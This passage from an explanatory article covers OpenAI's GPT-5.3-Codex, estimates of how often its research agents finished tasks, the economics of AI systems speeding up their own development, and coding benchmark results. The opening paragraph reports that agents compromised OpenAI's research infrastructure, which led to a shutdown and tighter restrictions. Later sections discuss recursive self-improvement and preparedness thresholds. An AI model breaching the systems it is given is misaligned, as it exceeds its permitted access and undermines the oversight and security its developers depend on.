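Security concerns can also limit research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In August, when early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined work on that model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by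 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers reused the freed chips within days, so the restrictions slowed work on Astra more than they slowed the laboratory as a whole.

### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI also estimated how often the agents finished what researchers asked of them. For the September post, it used an AI agent to review the sessions and classify the outcome of each task. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would have taken a person, as a proxy for difficulty, and calculated success rates after excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. Its chart omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

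From January to July, success generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The February announcement described this kind of supervised work, and it was still the usual way to get a long task done in the summer, even with better models.

Excluding tasks with no clear outcome could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases are probably not random. Checking whether a program runs is much easier than checking whether an analysis is sound, so the method probably favours tasks with a definite answer. An AI classifier may also miss the same errors as the agents it grades.

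On 18 November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. This time the headline figures covered only success without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Work handed to agents | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
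|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (1 August to 18 October) |
| Writing code for model inference and serving | not given | 25% (1 August to 18 October) |

Inference and serving means running a finished model and delivering its answers to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summed up the 25% figure as agents failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That can mislead, because the 25% counts only unaided successes, and the other 75% includes work that an agent finished after a person stepped in.

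Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task if the attempt fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating saves 3p − 0.5 hours on average. That is about 11 minutes at the March rate of 23%, and about 53 minutes, nearly five times as much, at the October rate of 46%. If checking takes an hour and a half instead, delegating loses time at both rates, which is why the Codex team's complaints about having too much code to review matter.

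It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison, so the series should not be combined with the one it published in September. It also cautioned that researchers might have changed which tasks they handed over, which alone could change the overall success rate a lot. For example, if the success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, and monitoring grew from a quarter of all tasks to three quarters, with serving code making up the rest, the overall rate would rise from 38.5% to 65.5% without any change in the agents. A change in tasks could also hide some of the improvement, because people who trust a tool more tend to give it harder work, and OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

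### The February jobs in the light of these figures

OpenAI put the job of monitoring first in its February account, and agents turned out to do it well. But noticing a problem is easier than explaining it. An agent can monitor a run successfully by reporting that a metric jumped, while the problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A require working out why. So a 79% success rate at monitoring in the autumn does not conflict with a low score on hard diagnoses in February.

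The repairs to the harness and the cache look different. The nearest category in the November figures is code for inference and serving, where agents working alone still failed or needed help three times out of four, even though they used models at least six months newer. Engineers were therefore probably closely involved in the February repairs. OpenAI also described the repairs that way, with team members using Codex rather than Codex running the service by itself.

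Agents can be useful for such work even if their unaided success rate is low. In July, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol for this kind of work to cut the cost of serving its models by up to 20%. An optimisation that passes its tests keeps saving money for as long as the software runs, while a failed attempt uses some computation and the time an engineer takes to reject it. If one attempt in four works, and engineers can easily tell which, that may be enough.

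OpenAI's researchers clearly thought the agents were worth having. In a survey of 101 people described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each of the six does the work of about 1.7 people. Respondents were guessing about a trade they didn't have to make, and they may have been thinking of the colleagues they could most easily spare. Still, this is one of the few published figures on how much researchers gain from agents, which is what the Preparedness Framework's definition of High is about.

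The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned that part of the increase could come from a switch to more expensive models or from changes in how models and harnesses behave.

### Whether better models arrived sooner

All of these figures describe help with tasks. The strong reading of OpenAI's claim is recursive self-improvement, which requires that this help produce better models faster. The evidence that it does was more suggestive in late 2026 than in February.

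In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine output. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but The Rundown AI reports that they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI did not claim as much in its February account. If the researchers are right, an AI system contributed to decisions about how to make a more capable successor, though "helped generate" could mean anything from supplying the central idea to making a useful remark.

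*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses data OpenAI has also published on 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured their log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token, on a fixed set of material from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. By release date, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fitted break is in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

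The coincidence proves little. Pretraining happens months before a model's release, so GPT-5.3-Codex can have contributed little to the earliest models on the steep part of the line, though it might have contributed more to later ones. Larger training runs, more chips and better data would also lower the loss, even if no agent had helped. Only a few of the 13 models come after the break, so one or two unusually good ones could change the line's slope considerably. A model that predicts OpenAI's code more accurately also isn't necessarily better at every kind of work.

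The closest thing to an outside measurement of the speed-up is a November assessment of Anthropic by METR, the research organisation that published the analysis of OpenAI's pretraining data. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment, that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. OpenAI's threshold for Critical capability amounts to a fivefold rate, well above the top of METR's interval, though the two measures differ.

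### How OpenAI rated other models

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High in self-improvement in February 2026, the same rating it had given GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI was still testing for High capability in self-improvement. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the day before the second research report, has a section on those evaluations, while in biology it covers evaluations for both High and Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card, also discusses its threat model for self-improvement, which describes how the capability could lead to harm.

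Meeting the "research intern" goal did not settle where a model stood on this scale, because the goal requires a model to carry out well-defined tasks under direction, while the High threshold depends on how much researchers gain from it. By October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, which by running time alone amounts to several assistants each. But those agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, which would be a poor record for an engineer. Whether many unreliable assistants are as useful as one good one depends on how quickly people can tell good work from bad, and neither Monorepo-Bench nor OpenAI-Proof Q&A measures that.

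In September, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards it. In November it again proposed public indicators but, according to EconoTimes, gave no date for its own next update.

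## The argument that AI building AI would speed up economic growth

OpenAI's launch post was about the pace of work inside one company. Within days, commentators had extended its claim to AI development as a whole, and during 2026 economists tried to work out whether a loop of this kind could speed up the growth of entire economies. The argument sometimes goes by the name "Boom Loop", a label of uncertain origin. It has four links:

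1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. Faster research produces better models.
3. Better models raise output, the total of goods and services that an economy produces.
4. Higher output pays for more computing power and more research, which go into the next models.

Each step in the argument can fail even if the others hold. A laboratory might run twice as many experiments and learn little more from them. Models might become much better at software but barely affect hospitals or building sites. A company whose models raise everyone else's output may earn too little from them to pay for the next ones.

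### From a launch post to a forecast

The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer quoted OpenAI's sentence about the model "creating itself" in his February essay *Something Big Is Happening*. According to *AI's self-improvement loop means each generation builds the next one faster*, he argued that each generation of AI helps build the next, which is smarter and so builds its own successor faster. He supported this with a timeline in which AI could not do arithmetic in 2022, passed the bar exam in 2023, wrote working software in 2024, and was doing most of the best engineers' coding by late 2025. People did most of the research behind this very fast progress, so the timeline cannot show that AI was already speeding up AI development.

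Ten days after the release, the technology analyst Benedict Evans recommended a viral post by a San Francisco developer, apparently Shumer, in his newsletter *15 February 2026* (2026). He suggested reading it "not to agree, but to see the psychology".

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) on 5 February, the day OpenAI released the model. He predicted that the leading American laboratories would automate large parts of their research and engineering during 2026. Within a year or two, he wrote, the effective workforce of each would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of it AI. He expected no single event to mark the change and thought nearly all of it would happen out of public view. A week later, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part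 II)* (2026), he discussed OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex.

The size of the workforce matters because so few people now do the most important work. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the researcher Tom Davidson estimates that fewer than a hundred people may produce the biggest innovations in AI. A laboratory with an AI system as good as they are could run thousands or millions of copies. Ball's forecast looked about right by October if measured only by how long agents ran. But OpenAI's agents still failed at most long tasks or needed help with them, so a day of an agent's work was worth much less than a day of a person's.

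In *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History*, published in The Free Press, Cowen (2026) called 5 February a historic date because the programming work behind new models had changed so much. *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, compares the gap of under two months between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex with earlier gaps of six months or a year. The post argues that at this rate OpenAI could easily manage four major updates in a year, and that by the third, the next might take only a month.

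That comparison depends heavily on where it starts, because the previous gap had been only a month. Four updates in a year turned out to be a safe guess: OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 models by late November. But companies choose their own version numbers, and counting releases doesn't measure how much better each one was.

### Feedback against diminishing returns

Whether a loop like this speeds up or fades depends on two opposing forces. Better technology helps researchers, but researchers also tend to use up the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the condition under which the feedback wins. The core of the mathematics fits in one equation:

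dy/dt = y^(1−β)

Here y is the level of technology, and dy/dt is the speed at which it rises. β is the strength of diminishing returns minus whatever help the technology gives to its own improvement. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, y^(−β). As y rises, the growth rate falls if β is positive, stays constant if β is zero, and increases if β is negative.

Suppose that y starts at 1. With β = 0.5, the solution is y = (1 + t/2)², which gives 6² = 36 at t = 10. With β = 0, it is y = e^t, ordinary exponential growth, which gives about 22,000 at t = 10. With β = −0.5, it is y = 1/(1 − t/2)². The bottom of that fraction reaches zero at t = 2, so y grows without limit before then. The time each doubling takes makes the difference easier to see:

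| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | Growth slows, but never stops |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Growth stays exponential |
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | Infinitely many doublings fit before t = 2 |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The times add up to exactly 2, at which point the equation gives an infinite value. Nothing real becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of energy, must limit growth before then. Economists call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising like this, and they call the point where the equation breaks down a singularity.

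It can be hard to tell early on which kind of growth is under way. With β = 0.05, y reaches 6.7 at t = 2, and with β = −0.05 it reaches 8.2. Noisy measurements could easily hide that difference, even though the growth rate falls forever in the first case and y diverges at t = 20 in the second. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. A laboratory's number could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, or stay below 1 while the laboratory progressed rapidly for other reasons, such as buying more chips. The pace of releases around February 2026 is therefore weak evidence either way.

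### The simulation with full automation

For most of history β has been positive. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. Davidson and colleagues ask how automation would change that pattern in an economy with several sectors, where research in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software helps people design chips, and better chips help people develop software. Automation strengthens both this feedback between sectors and a second one, in which higher output finances more research.

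They then ran a simple simulation, with numbers chosen to match recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and automation reaches 5% in the other sectors, the model economy reaches a singularity within six years.

The 5% is a modest assumption, but automating "all" software research is a strong one because it includes choosing what to work on, which OpenAI still left to people in September 2026. So the six years are an estimate of what would follow full automation, not a prediction of when it will come.

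World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the loop with a less extreme case, in which AI can do 20% of the tasks in every sector, including research. The AI workers raise output directly by producing goods and services, and indirectly by doing research. People can spend part of the extra output on chips to run and train more AI. On this account, whether the process explodes "has become a question of parameters".

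### Weak links

A common objection is that a process can go no faster than its slowest parts allow. The economist Charles Jones calls those parts "weak links". Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent on coding, and an agent makes the coding five times faster. Coding then takes 6 days and the project takes 76, so the project is only about 1.3 times faster. Even if the agent did the coding instantly, the project would still take 70 days, or about 1.4 times faster than before.

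Benjamin Jones (2025), another economist, applies this reasoning to research in general. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The launch post for GPT-5.3-Codex described some of the tasks but gave no figures for these three factors.

The most likely bottleneck in an AI laboratory is computing power for experiments. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips. But they might find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments, so more research effort could partly replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*,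 tried to measure how far it can do so, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of their model, with inconclusive results.

Defenders of the growth argument reply that weak links disappear as automation spreads. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, if AI does 90% of the work instantly, the project takes 10 days, and if it does 99%, the project takes one day. Automating the last few tasks speeds up the project far more than automating the first few, so modest gains today are weak evidence of what would happen near full automation. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated quickly enough.

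This reply works well for tasks that AI can learn to do. It works less well for tasks that involve waiting, because no amount of skill can build a chip factory overnight or finish a two-year medical trial in a week. Whether growth speeds up probably depends on how much of the remaining work is of that kind, and nobody has a good estimate of this for a whole economy.

### How strong the research loop was in 2026

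*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to quantify the loop within AI research. Nine economists, two of them at METR, released it in July and revised it in September. They looked for the conditions of a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. In the equation above, that means β is below zero.

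In their calibration, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- **The return to research:** how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes this number about 1.
- **The response of research to better AI:** how much research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. There is almost no direct evidence for this number.
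- **The response of AI to better algorithms:** about 6.5 points on the index for each 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when the same result takes half as much computing power to train.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the loop needs each extra point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

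The economists concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seemed to be getting stronger. They also thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, because it came from the engineers' own estimates. In a METR survey published in May, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Coding is also just one part of research, so research as a whole speeds up less than the engineers do.

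But the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold estimate were right and research effort had still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so Anthropic's 9% would be enough. Research effort has probably grown faster than that lately, which raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. These inputs are so rough that the calibration is more useful for showing what laboratories should measure than for ruling anything out.

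The two METR authors agreed. In a note published on 22 July, they called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). They had considered shortages of data, training chips and experiments, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Above all, they wanted laboratories to provide data, including how much each laboratory spends on each input to research and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

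Some of the 2026 evidence suggests that AI was helping with more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, though full self-improvement is "not there yet" and not inevitable. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an agent can write many that nobody needs. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is better evidence. In April, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Choosing well was the skill most clearly missing from the work of early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex.

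The evidence is weaker that this help was producing better models sooner. METR's November estimate for Anthropic and the faster gains in OpenAI's pretraining both suggest it was, but more chips would also produce better models without help from AI.

Better algorithms may also depend on those chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress of about 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If some new methods pay off only at large scale, a laboratory with many brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for bigger computers before it could use their ideas.

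Some of these improvements may also have an upper limit. If the software that runs a model on its chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. The cache that Codex repaired before the launch is limited too, since no cache can reuse more than 100% of the reusable text. Cunningham and colleagues expect this sort of work to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at improving, and progress then slows to the pace of everything else.

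### From better models to higher output

AI could greatly speed up AI research without speeding up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help researchers improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which people use in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow abilities to speed up AI research. These tend to involve work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and models learn that kind of work more easily than tasks with no clear right answer. So faster AI research might produce a run of results in mathematics and software while most businesses change slowly.

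Business surveys so far are consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may not notice small gains or know how much their staff use AI, but they would probably notice a large effect.

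AI's measured effect on the whole American economy was also modest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what GDP would have been without the boom in data centres. He found that the construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the extra spending by households made richer by rising share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. These effects come from spending, and would have appeared even if the models in the data centres were useless. Furman, writing in November, thought AI had also raised productivity slightly, but he called the evidence debatable.

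Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, with others who think growth of more than 30% a year is plausible. At 30% a year, an economy grows to almost 14 times its original size in a decade.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept most of the technical half of the argument. They believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable expectation. They expect the economic effects to arrive after long and unpredictable delays. They add that Anthropic, whose chief executive has spoken of growth of 10% to 15%, published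 a model of the economy that reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

The growth they forecast would still be a very large change, since an economy growing at 4.5% a year becomes about 55% bigger in ten years. But some countries have had similarly fast, steady growth before. Davidson and colleagues use "explosive" to mean that the growth rate itself keeps rising, which this forecast does not require.

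### Paying for the next models

The last link, from output back to computing power, already looked strong in one sense, because so much money was going into chips and data centres. In February, investors were discussing plans by the four largest platform companies to spend $650 billion. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than railways, motorways or telecommunications took in their booms.

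In this argument, higher output pays for the investment, but so far most of the money has come from other sources. Cunningham and colleagues note that although the leading laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, outside investors, expecting future profits, finance most of their spending. *AI and the global economy*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, describes the investment surge as increasingly financed by debt, and its productivity payoff as potentially large but uncertain and uneven across industries and countries.

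Investors can keep this up for years if they believe the returns are coming, but not indefinitely. Spending that began at 3.63% of GDP and doubled every year would exceed today's entire GDP in five years. Cunningham and colleagues call this the risk that "we 'run out of GDP'". Avoiding it would require AI to raise output quickly, or progress to come from better algorithms while spending levelled off.

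Local opposition is also a constraint, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Rising interest rates are another. Furman points out that the boom arrived when the economy was already at full employment and inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target, so higher rates would hold back other investment, such as housing.

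The loop could also run backwards if investors lost confidence before productivity rose. Furman estimates that if the data centre boom ended and the stock market lost its AI gains, the economy would lose roughly the growth that the two had added, and would lose it faster than it had gained it.

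## Coding and computer-use results

The growth argument depends on each new model being clearly better than the last. The scores OpenAI published on launch day show uneven gains for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was far better than GPT-5.2-Codex at operating a desktop computer and working in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It was about the same at fixing code in a large project, and it only matched GPT-5.2 at office work.

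### What the tests ask

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can change an existing program without breaking it. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, took real changes from the history of 41 codebases and turned them into 1,865 problems, of which 731 are public. An attempt runs as follows:

1. The model gets the codebase as it stood before the change, a description of the problem and a list of requirements. If the tests expect a function to have a particular name, the model gets that too.
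2. The model writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.
3. The evaluators run two groups of tests. One group failed before the change and should now pass, while the other passed before and should still pass. The patch has to satisfy both.

The original programmers' solutions average 107 lines across four files, and Deng and colleagues left out very small edits. On the public set, one percentage point equals about seven problems.

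Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so a percentage point is worth slightly less than one task. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), people wrote and checked each task. A task consists of an instruction, an isolated software environment, tests that check the outcome and a sample solution. The agent might have to compile a program, train a small model or work out why a system won't start. The tasks fall into 16 categories, including security, data science and games, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026).

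OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can use a desktop computer by looking at the screen. The model carries out everyday productivity tasks, and a script checks the result, for example whether a saved file has the right contents. People score about 72%.

SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs that clients paid for. OpenAI reported results on the "IC Diamond" part, which covers jobs for a single programmer. Automated tests check the work by operating the finished program much as a user would.

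GDPval covers well-specified office work from 44 occupations, such as making a spreadsheet or a presentation. Professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's. A score of 70.9% means that the model won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons, not that 70.9% of its work was correct.

### OpenAI's scores

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gain over GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
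| OSWorld-Verified | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% | 26.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% | 13.3 points |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | 74.6% | 76.0% | 81.4% | 5.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 0.4 points |
| GDPval (wins or ties) | 70.9% | not given | 70.9% | not given |

OpenAI called the SWE-Bench Pro result state of the art, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved only three more problems than its predecessor, 415 against 412. Either score could easily have moved by three points on a different set of 731 equally difficult problems. The result therefore gives no reason to think GPT-5.3-Codex was better at this kind of work.

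GPT-5.3-Codex solved only about 12 more Terminal-Bench tasks than GPT-5.2-Codex, but its failure rate was more than a third lower, at 22.7% compared with 36.0%. The failure rate fell by 43% on OSWorld-Verified, 23% on SWE-Lancer and only 1% on SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI didn't explain the pattern. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex had both scored about 38% on OSWorld-Verified, barely half the human score, so there may have been many easy gains left for training aimed at computer use. The same can't be said of SWE-Bench Pro, which developers had been targeting with their coding models for months, though many of its problems remained unsolved.

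The terminal result also helps explain how the model could have been more useful in its own development without improving on Monorepo-Bench. Monitoring a training run or tracing a cache fault involves running commands, reading logs and finding out what a system is doing. Terminal-Bench, where the model did improve, is closer to that work than Monorepo-Bench is.

OpenAI ran every test of GPT-5.3-Codex at "xhigh", the highest setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Customers who chose a lower setting to save time could expect somewhat worse results. The older models also ran at xhigh, except that GPT-5.2's GDPval score of 70.9% came from the "high" setting. GPT-5.3-Codex matched that score at the higher setting. For GDPval, it also used custom "skills", packaged instructions for a type of task, similar to those in OpenAI's earlier GDPval runs.

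The public part of SWE-Bench Pro probably overstates how well a model would do on a company's private code. Deng and colleagues also tested models on 276 problems from code they had bought from start-ups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems but only 15.7% of the ones from start-ups.

### The same score with fewer tokens

SWE-Bench Pro measures how many problems a model solves but not the resources it uses, so two models can get the same score even if one takes half as long.

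OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex used fewer tokens than any earlier model. The company's leaders said it needed less than half the tokens of GPT-5.2-Codex on the same tasks and generated each token more than 25% faster. If GPT-5.2-Codex wrote 100,000 tokens on a task at 50 a second, it would take about 33 minutes. GPT-5.3-Codex would write 50,000 tokens at 62.5 a second and finish in about 13 minutes, two and a half times as fast. If the task also included 20 minutes of running tests, which would take the same time with either model, the total would fall from 53 minutes to 33, making the agent only 1.6 times as fast.

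Some early users noticed the model's efficiency. David Manheim preferred Claude Opus 4.6 but called GPT-5.3-Codex "insanely efficient" and observed that it cleverly suppressed tool output it didn't need. This can save many tokens, because tool output stays in the prompt on every later pass.

### Steering and long runs

Benchmarks also test the model without a user. In SWE-Bench Pro, the model gets its instructions once and works alone until it submits a patch, whereas OpenAI designed GPT-5.3-Codex for people who watch and interrupt it. Codex posts frequent updates on its progress and main decisions. Users can ask questions or change the plan while it works, and it continues without losing context. OpenAI calls this steering, and users of the app first had to turn it on in the settings.

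Steering is useful on long jobs because the user can correct the agent before it finishes. If an agent misreads the request five minutes into an hour-long job, a user who has to wait for the end loses 55 minutes. Several users said steering was the feature they valued most. Steering depends on the harness as well as the model, so not all of the improvement comes from better training.

For long runs, Codex relies on compaction, which summarizes the earlier conversation. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.3-Codex worked on two browser games, one about racing and one about diving, over millions of tokens. Vals AI's *GPT 5.3 Codex* lists a context window of 400,000 tokens, so a conversation of two million tokens would fill it five times. After each summary, the model has to continue from a shortened record of what it has built and which faults remain.

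OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a skill for developing web games, then sent it preselected, generic follow-up prompts such as "fix the bug" or "improve the game". These prompts contain almost no design ideas, so the model had to find the faults and think of improvements itself. The games are therefore reasonable evidence that it could sustain a long project. They are weaker evidence of how often it would succeed, because OpenAI chose which projects to show and didn't report how many failed. OpenAI also provided no GPT-5.2-Codex versions of the games for comparison.

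OpenAI compared the two models on a simpler job by asking both to build a landing page, which introduces a product to new visitors. GPT-5.3-Codex showed the yearly subscription as a discounted monthly price, while the older model showed the yearly total. It also included three rotating customer quotations instead of one. OpenAI presented these choices as sensible defaults for a vague request. They save work, though a real business would have to replace the invented customers with real ones before publishing.

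### METR's time horizon

METR gave an outside estimate two weeks after the release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent would succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and says nothing about how long the agent runs. METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks, records their times, has the agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In an analysis of the method from 20 March, METR (2026) gives a formula that amounts to this:

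p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.3-Codex at the "high" reasoning setting, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 6 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 47 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.65. On this curve, the model has an 89% chance of success on a task that takes a person 15 minutes, 77% on a one-hour task and 30% on a 24-hour task.

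GPT-5.2 had time horizons of 6 hours 34 minutes and 55 minutes at the same setting, so METR's estimates show no progress from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was also level with models from December 2025 on SWE-Bench Pro and Monorepo-Bench. All three evaluations use well-specified software tasks that a program can check.

The estimates are rough, though. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions, which for this model would mean about 3 to 13 hours. The human times are also noisy, and a time based on only one person could be wrong by a factor of three. On 3 March METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.4, scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex, at 5 hours 42 minutes, even though it was run at a higher reasoning setting. That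 is weak evidence that OpenAI's models got worse, and the four-minute gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex is even weaker evidence of a difference between those two.

METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most paid work, where people draw on earlier conversations and knowledge of the codebase. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced team member might need much less time.

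By the time METR added GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, its tasks were becoming too easy to separate the best models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the task suite "nearly saturated" and says measuring stronger models will require longer tasks.

Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of models, ranked GPT-5.3-Codex second of 45 models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The model came third of 95 on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, and fifth of 55 on SWE-bench, an older benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro. Vals AI used the xhigh setting, as OpenAI had. These rankings put the model among the best at writing code. However, contest problems have precise instructions and a definite answer, which makes them easier for a model than an unclear request from a customer.

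### What users reported

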